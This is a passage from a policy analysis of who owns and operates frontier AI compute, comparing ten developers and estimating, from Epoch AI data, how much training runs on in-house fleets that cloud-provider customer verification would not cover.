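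Cutting off the power would also be a crude way to stop a training run, because it would affect everyone who relies on the site. Anthropic and Google rent machines at Colossus, and the federal government uses Grok. The government might one day want to stop a dangerous run, but the Justice Department has already gone to court to keep the turbines running.

Legislatures could make better use of permit paperwork without giving pollution officials any power over AI. For example, a state could require very large electricity users to report how many chips are on a site and who operates them, then check the answers against turbine inventories and utility meters.

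Local communities have the most influence before construction starts. Harress reports that American voters rejected many data center projects on November 3, days after Musk announced two more for Southaven. A town can block a project that would probably have met every air standard, but the developer can then look for a more welcoming town, possibly in another state.

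## How common in-house fleets may become among frontier developers

Customer verification would miss some frontier training at Google as well as at Meta and xAI. Google runs one of the world's largest public clouds, but it trains Gemini on its own machines, so checks on its cloud customers would not cover Gemini. This gap could grow. OpenAI and Anthropic still rent almost all their compute, but both have signed contracts that could give them control of far more hardware.

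### Ten developers compared

Five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, own most of the world's AI chips and are often called hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) noted in April that Meta was the only one of the five without a major cloud business. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only large independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the chips' users, who often don't own them.

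In this table, a company controls chips if it runs them and decides what they compute, even if a financing vehicle holds the title.

| Developer | Who controls the chips for its largest models | Does it rent from others? | Does it sell compute? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google | Yes, from SpaceX since October 2026 | Yes, public cloud | Epoch AI, September 2026; SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 |
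| Microsoft | Microsoft | Yes, from CoreWeave and Nscale | Yes, public cloud | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Amazon | Amazon | No large rental known | Yes, public cloud | Epoch AI, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Yes, almost everything | No, but it expressed interest in November 2025 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Mainly Amazon and Google | Yes, almost everything | No | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
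| Meta | Meta | Yes, from several cloud companies | No signed lease known by December 2026 | Meta's earnings calls, July and October 2026 |
| SpaceX/xAI | SpaceX | Probably a little | Yes, wholesale leases since spring 2026 | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026; Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Mistral | Cloud companies, with a move to its own chips under way | Yes | Yes, on a small scale | Company announcements, June 2025 and March 2026 |
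| DeepSeek | DeepSeek and its sister company, the hedge fund High-Flyer | No large rental known | No | DeepSeek's technical report, December 2024 |
| ByteDance | ByteDance | Yes, outside China | Yes, public cloud | News reports, 2025 |

Seven of the ten developers already train their largest models on chips they control. Of those seven, only Meta and DeepSeek have no known business selling compute.

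The evidence on developers outside the United States is the oldest. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40% of top speed, the training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the European threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek's fleet has probably grown since, but a cluster of that size would not have triggered any of the reporting rules discussed so far.

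ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, sells computing power through its cloud service, Volcano Engine. News outlets have reported that it also rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that it cannot legally buy for use in China. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access may restrict these rentals. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad.

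Mistral, a French developer that long relied on cloud companies, is moving its training in-house, but it planned from the start to sell some of the capacity. In June 2025 it announced Mistral Compute, a service that would use 18,000 Nvidia chips for Mistral's own models and for paying customers. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a data center near Paris with 13,800 chips. On the assumptions used for Colossus 2, those chips could perform roughly 10^26 FLOP in ninety days.

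### How much of the world's AI compute its owners use

Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate of how much AI compute its owners use themselves. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million of these were running by then.

Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100 equivalents running, of which about half served its cloud business. Meta had 1.72 million and Colossus had 0.55 million, almost all for their owners' use at the time. The share is therefore:

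(3.42 million × 0.5 + 1.72 million + 0.55 million) ÷ 16 million ≈ 25%

Across Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the three fleets, the share varies from about 20% to 33%. A longer installation time has a limited effect on the share because it reduces the three fleets as well as the world total. With a six-month delay, the share is about 28%.

The largest uncertainty comes from what the calculation leaves out. The cloud half of Google's compute includes business use of Gemini, Google's own model. Epoch AI roughly guesses that this use accounts for 35% of the cloud half, and counting it as Google's own raises the share from 25% to 29%. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together own about 35% of the world's AI compute, but there is no good public figure for how much of it they use themselves. Each 10% of their combined fleets used internally would add about 3.5 percentage points. Chinese companies could add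 up to five percentage points more. A reasonable range for the whole world is 25% to 40%.

The ownership figures are estimates. Epoch AI gets many of them by dividing Nvidia's revenue among its customers using analysts' reports, mostly from 2024. It also assigns ownership informally, so the chips that Valor's vehicles lease to xAI count as SpaceX's. That suits this calculation, because SpaceX decides how to use the chips.

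World totals include advertising systems, image generators and much else. For frontier developers alone, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025. The last column is a calculation from the same data:

| Developer | H100 equivalents used | 90% range | Of which in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Almost none |
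| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | About 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Almost none |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | About 905,000 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | About 554,000 |

Of the 6.1 million H100 equivalents available to the five best-equipped developers, about 3 million, or half, were in-house. The share could be as low as a third or as high as two-thirds if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. Meta and xAI together accounted for about a quarter of the total, and Google DeepMind for another quarter. Customer verification would therefore miss about half of the five developers' compute, even before OpenAI or Anthropic builds its own fleet.

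The in-house share may have fallen during 2026. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to each increase their compute about fourfold during the year, and the world total to roughly triple. If the other three developers' compute grew at the same rate as the world total, the in-house share would drop from 50% to about 43%.

Data on individual sites also suggest that few owners keep a large data center to themselves. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database in late 2026 were Colossus 2; the site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI; Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic; Meta's Prometheus; and a Microsoft site in Atlanta. Together they had about 4.9 million H100 equivalents. Only Prometheus, with 16% of that, served its owner alone. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%, so it could miss private fleets,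 especially small ones.

These figures go out of date quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, about 60% of all AI compute sold by the end of 2026 will have been sold that year.

### Why more developers may run their own hardware

The largest example is the ten-gigawatt campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026 from SB Energy, which the Japanese investor SoftBank controls (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). At the efficiency of Colossus 2, ten gigawatts would power about 9 million H100 equivalents, more than five times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

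Under a proposed 20-year lease of a 10 GW data center campus in Ohio, OpenAI would control the computing equipment, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI рассматривает аренду кампуса ЦОД в Огайо мощностью 10 ГВт* (2026). *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026), published while the deal was still under negotiation, described it as completing OpenAI's move from building compute to renting it, but that is true only of the buildings. If the final contract kept the reported terms, OpenAI would be moving its training in-house while renting more property. SB Energy would be a landlord, like the owners of Hyperion, and would have no record of chip-hours.

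OpenAI has also been in talks to install about 300 megawatts of its self-designed Jalapeño chips in a data center it will lease from SB Energy (The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*). A developer that designs its own chips has more reason to run its own data centers, because cloud companies do not normally stock a rival's custom hardware.

Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers and spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to its filing for a stock market listing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). By the end of June, it had also committed to about $321.4 billion in future leases (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic rents chips and buildings and has contracts for power. The chip leases run for five years, and some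 of the power contracts run for 20.

An ordinary cloud customer does not need a separate power contract, because the provider's price includes electricity. Anthropic's contracts suggest that it intends to put together the parts of a computing fleet itself. It could still hire another company to operate the machines, and that company would then keep the meters and logs.

Security of supply is probably the strongest motive for owning a fleet. SpaceX can end Anthropic's lease at Colossus on 90 days' notice. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI. A developer that rents from Google competes for chips with Google's own work on Gemini. But running a data center brings its own supply problems, as xAI found when it tried to power Colossus 2.

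A developer might also save money by running its own chips instead of renting them. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the gross margin of an ordinary company that rents out AI chips at about 30%, so direct costs are about 70% of the price. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). At that margin, Anthropic would have paid its providers about $2.7 billion more than their direct costs.

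Anthropic could not have saved the provider's whole margin, because part of it covers interest and overheads that Anthropic would have had to pay itself. Google saves more because it also designs its own chips. Epoch AI suggests that Google's AI lab may pay less than half what a cloud customer pays for similar Nvidia capacity.

The evidence that developers want secrecy is weaker. Most of Anthropic's compute bill went to research and development, and Downing reports that less than a third went to serving customers. Much of Anthropic's most sensitive work therefore runs on machines belonging to Google, Amazon and other companies that develop competing models. Those companies could learn the size and timing of a training run from their own meters. Anthropic still added SpaceX as a supplier in 2026, even though Grok competes with Claude. It evidently cared more about getting chips quickly than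 about hiding its use of them from a rival.

### Why few owners will keep all their compute

Cost limits how many developers can build a large fleet without outside help. ServerNews reported in June that the Ohio campus would cost at least $500 billion and that Nvidia would guarantee OpenAI's payments. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Meta's capital spending in the second quarter alone was about 65 times that amount.

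A developer without Meta's income has to borrow, and the interest can cancel much of the saving. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes financing from the chip designer Broadcom that covers Anthropic's chip rent. The interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If the full $42 billion were outstanding for five years, 9% interest compounded annually would add almost $23 billion.

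Existing contracts will also keep Anthropic in the cloud for years. It has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Some of these companies are also investors in Anthropic, and the same names appear among its suppliers, shareholders and lenders (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic is therefore likely to add an in-house fleet to its rented machines rather than replace them.

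These commitments are less risky than they would have been a year earlier. Zinner writes that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later. If growth slowed, though, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments and would have surplus capacity, which would give it a reason to start subletting.

A developer that needs all its compute in the long run can still have a temporary surplus, because new capacity arrives in large blocks. Colossus 2 had about 280,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026, 560,000 by early April and 1.1 million by August, according to Epoch AI. If a developer's needs doubled steadily over six months and it doubled its fleet at the start, an average of 28% of the fleet would be surplus over that period.

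The developer could use the surplus for more experiments, as Meta says it would, but the prices SpaceX charges make selling attractive. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had never seen a compute contract as large as SpaceX's that either side could end so quickly, and they explain why few companies can offer one. Specialist cloud companies borrow against multi-year contracts, so they cannot let a large customer leave after three months. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can take the risk but prefer longer deals that promote their own chips and services. Oracle and Meta are therefore the most likely to offer similar contracts.

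OpenAI may eventually sell computing capacity too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that the company was looking at ways to sell it directly to others. A company that built only for its own use could start selling part of its fleet within months of finishing a large site.

### In-house training can spread while sellers multiply

A developer can build an in-house fleet and also become a cloud company, as SpaceX has done at Colossus, though news coverage tends to treat the two as opposites. OpenAI could take control of its training hardware in Ohio without selling any capacity.

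For oversight, the number of developers that train models on their own hardware matters more than the number without a cloud business. Each developer that moves its training in-house removes a future training run from a provider that might have recorded it. If that developer later starts to sell computing capacity, a regulator gains some information about its customers but none about the developer's own models. The number of developers without a cloud business could therefore fall to zero while customer verification covered less frontier training than before.

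The number of compute owners that sell no capacity to others can also change quickly. If SpaceX gave notice to Anthropic, Google and Reflection as early as its contracts allow, all three would have left by early April 2027. SpaceX would get back roughly 830,000 H100 equivalents, almost half of its compute according to Epoch AI's latest figures. In ninety days it could use them for about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP of its own work, 26 times the threshold in the 2023 executive order. It would then have no large outside tenants, so duties that depend on having customers would cover little.

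SpaceX would give up about $2.3 billion a month in fees, so it is unlikely to do this without a strong reason. A breakthrough with Grok could be one. Sridhar Tayur, the Carnegie Mellon professor, asked in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article whether leasing was a one-off for SpaceX or would become a permanent business, and the contracts allow either.

A move to in-house training would be slow to reverse. A developer that has signed a 20-year lease on a campus and filled it with its own chips cannot easily go back to renting computing power. Its former cloud provider may not regain the training work for many years, and regulation that relies on cloud providers may not reach that work in the meantime.

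### Evidence to watch for

Over the next two or three years, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably run some of their own training hardware while still renting a great deal. Meta may join SpaceX in selling access to part of its fleet. Very few large developers would then keep all their hardware for their own use, but more of them would train at least some models where no cloud provider could see the work.

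Two OpenAI sites due in 2028 should help show whether in-house fleets are spreading. The first phase of OpenAI's Ohio campus is due to open that year. In late 2028, OpenAI is also due to have about 5.1 million H100 equivalents at a New Mexico site where Oracle will own the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. That is almost three times the compute OpenAI used across all sites at the end of 2025. If Ohio opens on time and OpenAI operates the hardware, in-house training will have spread to the developer that used the most compute in 2025. OpenAI will still depend mainly on renting if Ohio is late and New Mexico is on time.

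Anthropic's accounts will provide earlier evidence. Its spending on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 was about 5% of its compute bill. A sharp rise would suggest it was buying its own machines, but a low figure would not rule out an in-house fleet, because leased chips may not appear in capital spending. Investors would also need to know who operates the leased chips, and Anthropic could easily disclose this.

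Growth in demand could push developers toward in-house fleets or away from them. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than everyone else. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Well before then, they could no longer grow by taking capacity that cloud companies had built for other customers. They would have to pay for new data centers themselves or have a provider build them to order, as Oracle is doing in New Mexico.

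If rental prices fell, in-house training would spread more slowly because developers would have less reason to build their own fleets. Owners such as SpaceX would also earn less from leasing, so more of them might take their chips back and stop selling capacity. If prices stay high, developers will have more reason to build and owners will have more reason to sell. Signs of that would include Meta signing a lease to rent out computing capacity, or SpaceX's tenants staying through 2027 even though they could leave at any time with three months' notice.
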